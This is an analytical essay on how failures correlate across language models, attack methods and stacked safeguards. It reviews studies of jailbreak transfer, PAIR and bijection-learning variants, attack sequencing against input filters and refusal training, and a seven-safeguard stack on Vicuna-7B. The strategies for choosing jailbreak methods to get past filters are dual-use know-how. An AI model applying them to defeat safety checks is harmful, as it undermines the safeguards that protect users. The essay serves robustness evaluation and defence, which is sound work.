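Researchers have far more data on language models' ordinary mistakes than on attacks against them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average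 was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

They then used a regression to estimate how the same-answer rate changes with the two models' characteristics. The last row below is the sum of the models' separate accuracy terms.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
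| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This could happen without the models themselves being more alike. Accurate models tend to get only the harder questions wrong, and if those questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, the same-answer rate will rise.

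Models from different developers also can't be assumed to fail independently. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. Suppose 70% of mistaken models pick one wrong option, 20% pick another and 10% pick the third. Two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), not far below the 60% on Helm.

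Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at every question. For each pair of models, they divided the number of times both gave the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one was wrong. They call the result correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA). The value they expect by chance is

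CWA_exp = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong when at least one is, if their errors are independent. The number h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question, averaged over questions, so it rises when there are tempting wrong answers. The corrected measure is

κ = (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp)

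If both models are wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.5, CWA_exp is 0.088. An observed CWA of 0.25 then gives a κ of 0.18.

Some correlation remained after the correction. Average κ was about 0.14, both for the pairs of models whose answers to open-ended prompts were closest in meaning and for the pairs furthest apart. Tieman and Markou also measured shared structure by testing how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character occurs. This measure was more closely related to κ, which averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared structure and 0.086 for the pairs with the least.

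κ corrects for tempting answers but not for hard questions, so even κ doesn't isolate a special resemblance between two models. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions wrong in one half of a test and none wrong in the other, with independent errors on every question. With h at 0.5, κ is 0.14. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure reflects both how often models fail together and how often they choose the same answer.

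These results are only indirect evidence about transfer attacks, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Tieman and Markou attacked any models. As in the software experiments, nobody chose the inputs to make a particular model fail. A jailbreak also exploits a different weakness, in how a model refuses requests. Two models may share factual mistakes because they learned from the same text, yet refuse harmful requests differently because their developers used different refusal training.

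Still, models' behaviour on ordinary inputs is somewhat informative about whether attacks will transfer. Angell and colleagues found that similar responses to harmless instructions were correlated with jailbreak transfer, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that low confidence in an unaltered photograph was correlated with transfer. Correlated errors on ordinary inputs are a good reason not to assume that two models will fail independently under attack, but they don't measure how correlated those failures will be.

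### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Two models can share large components and still not be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that take an image and text as input and output text. Such a model usually joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small connecting network. The researchers used gradients to optimise a single image to make the model comply with many different harmful requests. A language model judged whether the replies were both harmful and helpful.

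The attack always worked on the model it was built on, usually within 500 steps. It had little or no effect on other models, including those with the same image encoder or the same language model. To find any transfer, they had to test models that were nearly copies of each other:

| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | about 15–30% | about 87.5% |
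| Same starting weights, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes over the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same starting weights, connecting network trained separately first | no transfer | no transfer |

Attacking more models at once didn't improve transfer unless they were very similar to the target. An image optimised against eight models jailbroke all eight and none outside the group. The optimisation took about as many steps as an attack on one model, so the eight surrogates barely constrained the search. When the eight were near-copies of the target, the image worked almost as well on the target as on them, unless the target's connecting network had gone through the separate first stage of training.

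The image's success on all eight attacked models was therefore no evidence that it would work on a ninth. As with the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, new attacks on each model always succeeded, but an image built on one model rarely worked on another.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the way image information enters the language model affects transfer, since the separate first stage of training changes the connecting network and was enough to prevent transfer. They also suggest that images give the attacker so much freedom that the optimiser can easily find one that exploits quirks of the attacked models. A 20-token piece of text can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, whereas an image of the size they used can take more than 10 to the power of a million. This freedom can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on ordinary image classifiers also have an enormous number of possible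 alterations and often transfer.

The result applies to one kind of attack on open models available in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated methods. They also cite a study by Niu and colleagues that claimed transfer between open vision-language models, but note important differences between the two experiments. A defender therefore can't assume that transfer rates are near zero for vision-language models in general, and would need to test any new attack method on their own held-out models.

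## Measured overlap between attack methods

An attacker can keep the same surrogate and change the attack method. A second method is worth trying if it succeeds on inputs where the first failed, but its success rate alone doesn't show how many such inputs there are.

### Marginal gain and the Union–Best gap

Let S be the methods an attacker has already tried and U(S) their union rate. The marginal gain of another method m is the share of all inputs on which m succeeds and every method in S fails:

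gain(m | S) = U(S ∪ {m}) − U(S)

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, use a related measure, the Union–Best gap. It compares the union rate with the highest single rate:

gap(S) = U(S) − max pᵢ

With two equally strong methods, the gap equals the marginal gain of the second. Suppose A and B each succeed on 40% of inputs:

| Relation between A and B | Union rate | Union–Best gap | B's success rate where A failed |
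|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed on the same inputs | 40% | 0 points | 0% |
| Independent | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| Never succeed on the same input | 80% | 40 points | 67% |

A positive gap is therefore weak evidence that methods complement each other, because independent methods also produce one, as do two runs of the same randomized method. The gap has to be compared with its value under independence, which is 24 points here.

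A method's marginal gain stays the same or shrinks as the attacker adds others. An attacker with time for k methods can start with the strongest and keep adding the one with the largest marginal gain. This achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best union rate that any k of the methods could reach, according to a classic result that *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends.

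Another way to measure a method's contribution is to remove it from the full set and see how far the combined result drops. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) does this for attacks that guess whether a record was in a model's training data. Combining attacks improved results at around seven attacks, with diminishing returns after ten. A method can be useful even if removing it causes no drop. If two methods succeed on the same inputs and no other method does, removing either one leaves the result unchanged, but removing both loses all those inputs.

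### AutoAttack

Goodfellow's advice to pick the best attack for each input became common practice through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change to the image that changes its label, and Square Attack, which searches at random using only the model's output scores. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. By 2022, a public leaderboard had used it to rank more than 120 defended models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

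In their main results, Croce and Hein report the robust accuracy of 46 defended models under each attack and under all the attacks combined. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. On 39 of the models, the strongest single attack came within half a percentage point of the combination, and the largest gap was 2.17 points. This fits the earlier remark in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the strongest single attack often comes close to the result of using the strongest attack for each input.

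One of the models classified 89.69% of unaltered images correctly, and each of the four attacks alone reduced this to between 59.54% and 66.63%. If the attacks had failed independently on the images that the model got right, all four together would have reduced its accuracy to about 20%. They actually reduced it to 59.53%, so the three weaker attacks together succeeded on one image in 10,000 that the strongest attack missed.

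All four attacks work directly on the target, which probably explains much of the overlap. Whether an adversarial example exists within the permitted alteration depends on the model and the image, not on the attack. Attacks that find an example for nearly every image that has one must therefore succeed on nearly the same images. Transfer attacks usually succeed much less often, so the sets of images they succeed on can differ more.

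The combination is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong method. On one defended model, the first version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48%, while the second reduced it to zero. The second version was the most reliable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. Each of the others fell at least 59 points behind on some model. The Union–Best gap doesn't measure this risk because it compares the combination with the best single method for each target, and a transfer attacker usually has to choose a method without knowing which is best.

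### Images that are hard for every method

*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) compares three methods designed for transfer. DI transforms the image during the attack, DWP prunes the surrogate to imitate a group of models, and TAIG combines image transformations with other ways of steering the attack. Each of 48 image classifiers served as both surrogate and target, and the tests used 100 photographs that every classifier labelled correctly. Most of the results exclude surrogates with an architecture similar to the target's.

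They measured success by distortion, the average size of the change per pixel. For each photograph, they took the direction of change computed from the surrogate and found the smallest step in that direction that fooled the target. They object to the usual success rate because it can make a robust surrogate look better than it is. Fooling such a surrogate takes a large change, which will also fool many weaker models whatever its direction.

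To compare targets, they placed each transfer attack on a scale between two reference attacks:

T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_direct)

Each D is an average distortion. D_direct comes from the best of four attacks with full access to the target, and D_query from the best of three attacks that use only the target's labels and up to 2,000 queries. If D_direct is 1, D_query is 9 and the transfer attack needs an average distortion of 5, T is 0.5. A negative T means that the transfer attack needs more distortion than the query attack.

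With a randomly chosen surrogate, T was −0.16 for DI, −0.12 for TAIG and −0.72 for DWP, so all three did worse than querying the target. With the best surrogate for each photograph, T was 0.52, 0.46 and 0.34, respectively.

Photographs that needed a large distortion with one method tended to need one with the others too. Maho and colleagues show this by plotting the distortions for two methods against each other, but they don't give a correlation coefficient. The plots pool all photographs, surrogates and targets, so some of the agreement may come from pairs of models between which nothing transfers well. Still, the pattern fits what Ozbulak and colleagues found about easy and hard source images.

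The best surrogate varied more from photograph to photograph. When Maho and colleagues compared groups of up to ten surrogates, one was typically well ahead of the rest, but it was the best choice on only about 60% of photographs. That share fell quickly as they added surrogates. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the group's size, because in a group of two, one surrogate must be best on at least half the photographs. It also doesn't show how much less effective the attack would be with the second-best surrogate.

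An image can be hard from every surrogate even when no surrogate is best for every image. In this invented example, the numbers are the distortions needed to fool one target:

| Image | From surrogate P | From surrogate Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.92, and image 4 is the hardest to attack from either surrogate. But P is the better surrogate for images 1 and 2, and Q for images 3 and 4. At a distortion limit of 5.5, P succeeds on images 1 and 2, and Q on images 1 and 3. The Union–Best gap is then 25 points, and φ between the successes is zero despite the strong correlation in distortion. At a limit of 6.5, Q succeeds on the first three images and P adds nothing. The measured overlap can therefore depend heavily on how much distortion a study permits.

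Methods that use the same surrogate probably overlap more because they all follow its gradients. A better method may use those gradients more efficiently, but changing the surrogate can change the attack's direction.

The methods still didn't overlap completely. When Maho and colleagues chose the best of seven attacks for each photograph, including four ordinary ones not designed for transfer, T rose from 0.52 to 0.65. Some of the ordinary attacks beat DI on photographs that needed little distortion. This advantage matters less to an attacker with a fixed limit on distortion, since both methods would probably succeed on those photographs.

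The 0.65 also depends on knowing the best surrogate and method for each photograph. Maho and colleagues propose a way to guess them, called FiT, which multiplies a surrogate's similarity to the target by a measure of how well its adversarial example works on the attacker's other models. FiT scored 0.40 when it chose only the surrogate for DI, and 0.48 when it also chose the method. Measuring similarity took 200 queries to the target. The test on the attacker's own models, used alone, scored 0.38 and needed no queries.

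### Variants of one jailbreak

Many jailbreaks have settings that the attacker must choose, and papers often report only one or a few combinations. Maple and colleagues argue that papers should report the success rate of every variant tested, together with two summary measures. One is Union Coverage, which is the union rate across the variants. The other is the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

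VSM is zero when every variant works equally well and near 1 when the best rate is far above a typical variant's.

The experiment used two attacks on 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request after each refusal. It was run with three instruction templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Bijection learning teaches the target a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. It was run with 36 combinations of cipher strength and number of examples. In the table below, the PAIR rows use three rounds, and the last column is the independence estimate calculated from the separate rates.

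| Attack and target | Variants | Best rate | Union rate | Union–Best gap | Independence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 19 points | 93% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 18 points | 96% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% | 19 points | over 99.9% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% | 33 points | 96% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% | 26 points | 64% |

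Maple and colleagues describe the variants as complementary because different ones succeed on different requests. In every row where the union could have noticeably exceeded the independence estimate, it was lower than the estimate, so the variants' successes overlap more than they would by chance. The PAIR templates came closest to independence, with a union of 48% and an estimate of 49% after a single round on Mistral.

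More attempts can also produce a large gap. Maple and colleagues compare one run of the best template with one run of each of three templates. PAIR's rewriting model samples its text at random, so three runs of the best template would probably also have broken more requests than one. Without results from three such runs, it isn't clear how much of the 19-point gap on Mistral comes from using different templates.

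The VSM depends heavily on which variants a study includes. For PAIR on Mistral it is 0.425, but that mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds. With only the three-round runs, it falls to about 0.14. For bijection learning on Mistral it is 0.803, but it falls to about 0.19 with only the six variants at the most successful cipher setting. By the paper's definition, that setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't disguise the request. The high VSM for bijection learning may mostly reflect how badly small models read ciphers.

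The main objection Maple and colleagues consider is that the best rate is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that it is useful but reply that it omits requests that only other variants can break. Their reply is right for an attacker who can try every variant. For an attacker with one attempt, even the best rate is too high unless they know in advance which variant suits the target. If they choose a variant at random, their chance of success is the mean rate.

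A union rate is therefore most informative when reported with the number of attempts behind it. Maple and colleagues show this well by plotting how coverage grows as they add the most useful remaining variant, although they choose the order after seeing the results. Their evidence is limited to two attacks, three small open models and 100 requests.

### Agreement about surrogates

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them defended against adversarial examples. They report average error rates but not which images each attack succeeded on, so their results don't give a union rate. The results do show whether different attacks work best with the same surrogates.

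Most of the nine attacks did better against defended targets when the surrogate was also defended. On ImageNet, seven did better with any of three defended surrogates than with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, eight did.

The best choice of defended surrogate depended much more on the attack. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, the least robust of the three was the best surrogate for four attacks and the worst for the other five. Fenaux and colleagues then ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack the others. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its attack success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

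A surrogate that works well with one method may therefore be a poor choice for another. When researchers test several methods on a single surrogate, a method may look weak only because it pairs poorly with that surrogate.

### Choosing the next method after a failure

An attacker can use the result of each attempt to choose the next method, but this has limited value on a single input. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, and stops after the first success, they will always try the methods in the same fixed order.

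The order in which methods are tried still matters. Suppose A succeeds on 50% of inputs, B on 45%, and C on 30%. A also succeeds on every input where B succeeds, but on none where C does. Trying A and then B, the two methods with the highest success rates, succeeds on 50% of inputs, while trying A and then C succeeds on 80%.

Feedback becomes more valuable when failures differ from one another. Suppose a target has an input filter as well as its own refusal training, and each input yields to only one of three methods:

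| Share of inputs | Method that works | Result of trying A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | success |
| 40% | B | blocked by the filter |
| 40% | C | refused by the model |

With two attempts per input, the best fixed pair is B and C, which succeeds on 80% of inputs. An attacker who starts with A, the weakest method, then uses B after a block or C after a refusal, succeeds on every input. Each method's own success rate is the same in both cases.

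Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that if the outcomes of the available choices are independent and each choice adds less as others are made, the best strategy that uses feedback achieves on average at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as much as the best one that doesn't. Without independence, the advantage of feedback can be much larger. For example, an attacker might have 100 methods, exactly one of which works on each input, with each method equally likely to be the one that works, and a test prompt whose error message shows which one it is. An attacker who sends the test prompt first always succeeds on the second attempt, while one who tries a fixed pair of methods succeeds on 2% of inputs.

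Golovin and Krause studied strategies that always choose the option with the highest expected gain, given the results so far. Such strategies achieve at least 63% of the best possible average result if new observations never increase the expected gain from any remaining option. The filter example doesn't meet this condition, because seeing a block raises B's chance of success from 40% to 100%.

An attacker with many inputs can also save attempts by dropping each input once an attack on it succeeds, as Goodfellow recommends. In the filter example, running B and C on all 100 inputs takes 200 attempts and breaks 80 inputs. Running B on all 100, C on the 60 that remain and A on the last 20 breaks every input in 180 attempts. This works even if the attacker can't tell one failure from another.

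Results on early inputs can also show which kind of target the attacker faces. In the tests of Fenaux and colleagues on CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack, had these average error rates:

| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |

If half of all targets are defended, an attacker who always uses the undefended surrogate gets an average error rate of 50.6%. An attacker who starts with it and switches surrogates if the first few images fail can approach 57.5%. A few images would usually be enough to identify the kind of target, because the error rates on the two kinds differ so much.

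The PAIR results suggest that feedback can also help within a single method. PAIR's strongest template on Mistral succeeded on 24% of requests after one round. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 56%, and differences in difficulty between requests would normally lower that figure, but the actual rate after three rounds was 69%. All three templates beat the independence estimate on Mistral, by 6 to 13 points, while on Qwen they came within about 3 points of it. Each rate comes from only 100 requests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. PAIR rewrites its prompt after seeing each refusal, which could offset the usual drop in success rate as the harder requests are left.

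## Separating shared failure from difficulty, chance and grading

Two columns of a success matrix can be correlated for reasons that have little to do with the models, methods or safeguards they represent. Some requests are easy for almost any attack, which raises φ. Most attacks involve some luck, which lowers it. Grading errors can move it either way. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these influences by attacking a language model through seven safeguards. An entry of 1 in their success matrix means an attack got past the safeguard and drew a harmful response.

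### Seven safeguards and three questions

The target was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests and each safeguard, an automated search looked for a prompt that worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole procedure three times, with these average results:

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% |
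| Early-layer probe | classifies prompts from the model's internal activations at an early layer | 75% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | looks for unusual character patterns in the prompt | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | classifies prompts from activations at a middle layer | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability | 72% |
| Perturbation aggregator | tries several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% |
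| Guard model | a separate model that checks prompts and responses | 3% |

Only the perturbation aggregator and the guard model made a clear difference. Each search against a safeguard started from the final prompts from the search with no safeguard, so it had more time to succeed. The two rates of 75% therefore don't mean that the corresponding safeguards helped the attacker.

"These two safeguards fail together" can mean three things. Two attacks, each built against one safeguard, may both succeed on the same request, a single prompt may get past both safeguards, or an attacker working against the combined system may succeed. The rate at which one of these happens doesn't determine the rates of the others, as an invented example shows. Safeguard A blocks prompts of more than 100 words, safeguard B blocks prompts below a minimum length, and every prompt that gets through draws a harmful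 response. For each request, the attacker writes one prompt to beat A and another to beat B.

| B's minimum | Length of the prompts for A and B | Separate attacks both succeed | Same prompt passes both | Attack on the stack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 30 and 300 words | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 words | 75 and 75 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 words | 30 and 300 words | 100% | 0% | 0% |

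With a minimum of 50 words, a 75-word prompt can get past every safeguard in the stack, whether or not the separate attacks used prompts of that length. With a minimum of 150 words, no prompt can get past all of them, although each safeguard is still as easy to beat on its own.

### Two runs with no safeguard

In the tests with separate attacks, φ measures how much the attacks on the two safeguards in a pair succeeded on the same requests. It ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard model. These values would be strong evidence of shared weaknesses if the natural comparison were zero.

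For comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between each pair of the three search runs against the model with no safeguard, which used different random seeds. The values of φ were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Because no safeguard was present, this correlation mostly reflects which requests are easy for the attack.

Five of the fifteen pairs were above 0.620, and the highest exceeded it by only 0.026. The three control values differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack produce. A φ of about 0.6 is still far from zero, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently.

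Sharing random seeds can make the results for different safeguards more alike. In an earlier version of the study, different safeguards used the same stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that never blocked anything faced exactly the same search. Their results differed only because of noise in the grading.

The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110, which may look like evidence of diversity. But the guard let through only 3% of attacks, and φ can't be high when two success rates are so different. Yang gives the highest possible value for rates p₁ ≤ p₂:

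φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The guard model let through 3% of requests and the likelihood filter let through 72%. At these rates φ can be at most 0.11, which is also the observed value. This φ therefore means that nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

Chance can also lower φ. The pairs with the perturbation aggregator had the lowest values of the fifteen, from 0.488 to 0.553, but repeated attacks on the aggregator agreed with one another at only 0.421. A standard correction for such noise divides φ by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated runs against each safeguard. For the aggregator and the likelihood filter, this gives 0.532/√(0.421 × 0.576) = 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation. The same happened with eight of the 21 pairs. The correction gives no usable estimate in those cases, but it does show that the overlap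 is about as large as such noisy results allow.

The same control would help compare attack methods. Suppose methods A and B have equal success rates, and φ between them matches φ between two runs of A. One attempt with each then succeeds on as many requests as two attempts with A.

### The random-intercept model

To estimate how much of the correlation comes from difficulty, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a random-intercept model to all the safeguards, requests and runs together:

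logit P(success) = α_d + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The constant α_d describes how easily attacks get past safeguard d. The random intercept uᵢ describes how easily request i succeeds, and it is the same for every safeguard. Given α_d and uᵢ, the outcomes are independent. This is the Eckhardt–Lee model with a specific distribution of difficulty.

The fitted σ was 2.73, which is large. If an attack on an average request has a 50% chance of success, the chance is 94% for a request one standard deviation easier and 6% for one that is one standard deviation harder. Researchers often express this as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between requests:

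σ² / (σ² + π²/3) = 7.45 / (7.45 + 3.29) = 0.69

The π²/3 is the variance of the logistic distribution, which stands for everything that differs between attempts on the same request.

The model predicts an average φ of 0.487 across the fifteen pairs if difficulty is all that the safeguards share. The observed average was 0.585, so by this calculation difficulty accounts for 83% of it.

A second calculation doesn't rely on the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded with no safeguard, and then computed the correlation that remained between safeguards after allowing for it. The usual formula for such a partial correlation is

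φ_partial = (φ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁ and r₂ are now the correlations of the two columns with the difficulty measure. With φ at 0.585 and both of the others at 0.707, for example, the result is 0.17. In the study, the average fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%, and the values for individual pairs ranged from 0.002 to 0.268.

The true remainder may be smaller than 0.171. Three runs with no safeguard give only four levels of difficulty, and differences in difficulty within a level still make the columns correlate. The design may also have added to the correlation, because searches against different safeguards began with prompts from the run with no safeguard and so could share good or bad starting points.

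There is also no single correct figure for the share due to difficulty. In Yang's tests of checks on AI agents' actions, it ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks were used to measure difficulty and what counted as a miss. Another weakness of the random-intercept model is its assumption that a request that easily gets past one safeguard will easily get past all of them. The guard model blocked almost everything regardless of difficulty, and pairs that included it were less correlated than the random-intercept model predicted.

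### The same prompt against every safeguard

In a deployed stack, all the safeguards face the same prompt. To test them under this condition, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 prompts from one run of the experiment, 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search with no safeguard. They tried every prompt on every safeguard and on the unprotected model. The φ between pairs of safeguards now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000.

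The correlation of 1.000 is between the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, neither of which blocked a single prompt. The model gave its usual response every time, so both columns are copies of the column for no safeguard. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two safeguards, which work in quite different ways, share a deep weakness.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | φ with no safeguard |
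|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 |

The priming prompt and the aggregator work by changing what the model generates, so they affect the results without blocking anything.

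The last column almost determines the correlations between pairs of safeguards. If one safeguard does nothing, its φ with any other safeguard equals the other safeguard's φ with no protection. In the eighteen pairs where at most one safeguard changed what the model generated, the pair's φ was within 0.040 of the smaller of the two safeguards' values in that column. Calculating φ between the safeguards without the unprotected model would therefore have revealed very little about how their mechanisms differ.

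The safeguard that prompts faced explained 97.7% of the variation in success rates, while the search that had produced them explained only 0.7%. Four of the seven safeguards left the target almost unchanged, so attacks had little to specialise in. High success rates against safeguards the prompts weren't built for could therefore be mistaken for evidence that attacks transfer well. For instance, prompts built against the likelihood filter succeeded on 71% of requests behind the priming prompt and 68% behind the early-layer probe.

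The number of blocked prompts can also be misleading. On a second target, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its φ with the no-safeguard condition was still 0.965 because almost all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards in combination. They left the guard model out of most of these tests because the success rate with it was only about 2%, which left too few successes to compare. The attack on the other six together succeeded on 57.3% of requests, slightly lower than the 64.7% for the best of the six on its own.

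Testing the safeguards separately would have predicted a success rate of 47.3% against the stack, the share of requests on which all six separate attacks succeeded. The attack on the stack succeeded ten percentage points more often. The prediction already includes the overlap between the safeguards; multiplying the separate success rates would have given about 14%. Measuring the overlap removed most of the error but still made the stack look safer than it was, and the same happened with all four pairs attacked in combination.

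Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests can't show. Chance seems to explain much of the gap. The prediction counts a request only if six separate searches all succeed, whereas someone attacking the stack needs only one successful search. If six safeguards did nothing and each search had a 90% chance of success on a given request, an attack on the stack would succeed 90% of the time, but all six separate searches would succeed only 53% of the time.

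One of the pairs comes close to this situation. Neither the likelihood filter nor the token-anomaly statistic blocked any of the prompts in a test of 100 attacks. Together they allowed 72% of attacks, about the same as no safeguard, but the separate tests predicted 65%. Two runs with no safeguard, each with a success rate of 0.74 and a φ of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

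of requests. That is seven points below the rate for one run, and the gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points. For six such runs, a Beta distribution with the same mean and φ gives about 0.56. The actual prediction was lower, at 0.473, partly because the aggregator does offer some protection. The ten-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the six safeguards undermine one another.

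Better evidence of interaction comes from 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused at least once. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused in any of the individual tests. The result was the same in all three runs and involved no search, so luck in finding a prompt can't explain it. The priming prompt changes the instructions the model sees, and the aggregator then takes a vote over altered copies, so together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

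Interactions between safeguards could also make a stack more resistant to attacks than separate tests suggest, as in the last row of the word-length example. The only way to find out whether they do is to attack the whole stack.

### A second target and a second attack

Both targets in the study are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and all the attacks use a single message. The second target, Llama 2, refuses much more readily than Vicuna, and the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests even with no safeguard. With so few successes, the control was too unstable to use. Its three values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, and the φ of every pair of safeguards fell within that range of their average, 0.304.

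This is to be expected when successes are rare. If two columns of 100 requests each contain 15 successes, one more request on which both succeed raises φ by 0.08, so three can turn a weak correlation into a moderate one. One pair of control runs is therefore not enough. After two runs on Llama 2, no pair of safeguards had exceeded the control value of 0.504, but the third run lowered the average control value, and eight pairs then exceeded it.

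Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation on Llama 2, compared with 71% on Vicuna. Attacks succeeded against the six-layer stack on 6.3% of requests, again more than the predicted 1.3%. On the same prompts, the perturbation aggregator reduced attack success from 76% to 54% on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the Vicuna tests with another kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites its prompts based on the target's replies. This attack searched a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack, and succeeded less often against every safeguard except the guard model. It got past the guard on 19% of requests, up from 3%. In 55 attempts only the rewriting attack got past the guard, and in 6 only the original attack did. A smaller search can't explain a higher success rate, so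 the guard's near-perfect record against the first attack depended on the kind of attack it faced.

The comparison between safeguards gave much the same result as before. Only one of the fifteen pairs exceeded the control value of 0.296, and only by 0.030. With no safeguard present, the φ between the two attacks was about 0.21. This low value mostly reflects their unequal success rates, 22% for the rewriting attack and 74% for the original search, rather than differences in which requests were easy for each. The original search also succeeded on 61 of the 67 attempts on which the rewriting attack succeeded.

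This method can measure whether two safeguards fail together only if both fail reasonably often. The more effective the safeguards are, the less we can learn about their overlap from a study of this kind, and better data on these models wouldn't remove that limit.

### How grading errors change a correlation

All these results also depend on the language model that graded whether each response was harmful. When it graded the same response twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. Grading a full set of responses twice gave a φ of 0.926 between the two sets of verdicts. The φ between two runs of the attack was much lower, at 0.620, so most of the difference between runs comes from the search, not the grader.

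Random grading errors lower φ, but consistent ones can raise it. If no attack ever works but the grader always counts the responses to the same 10 of 100 requests as successes, any two columns have a φ of 1.

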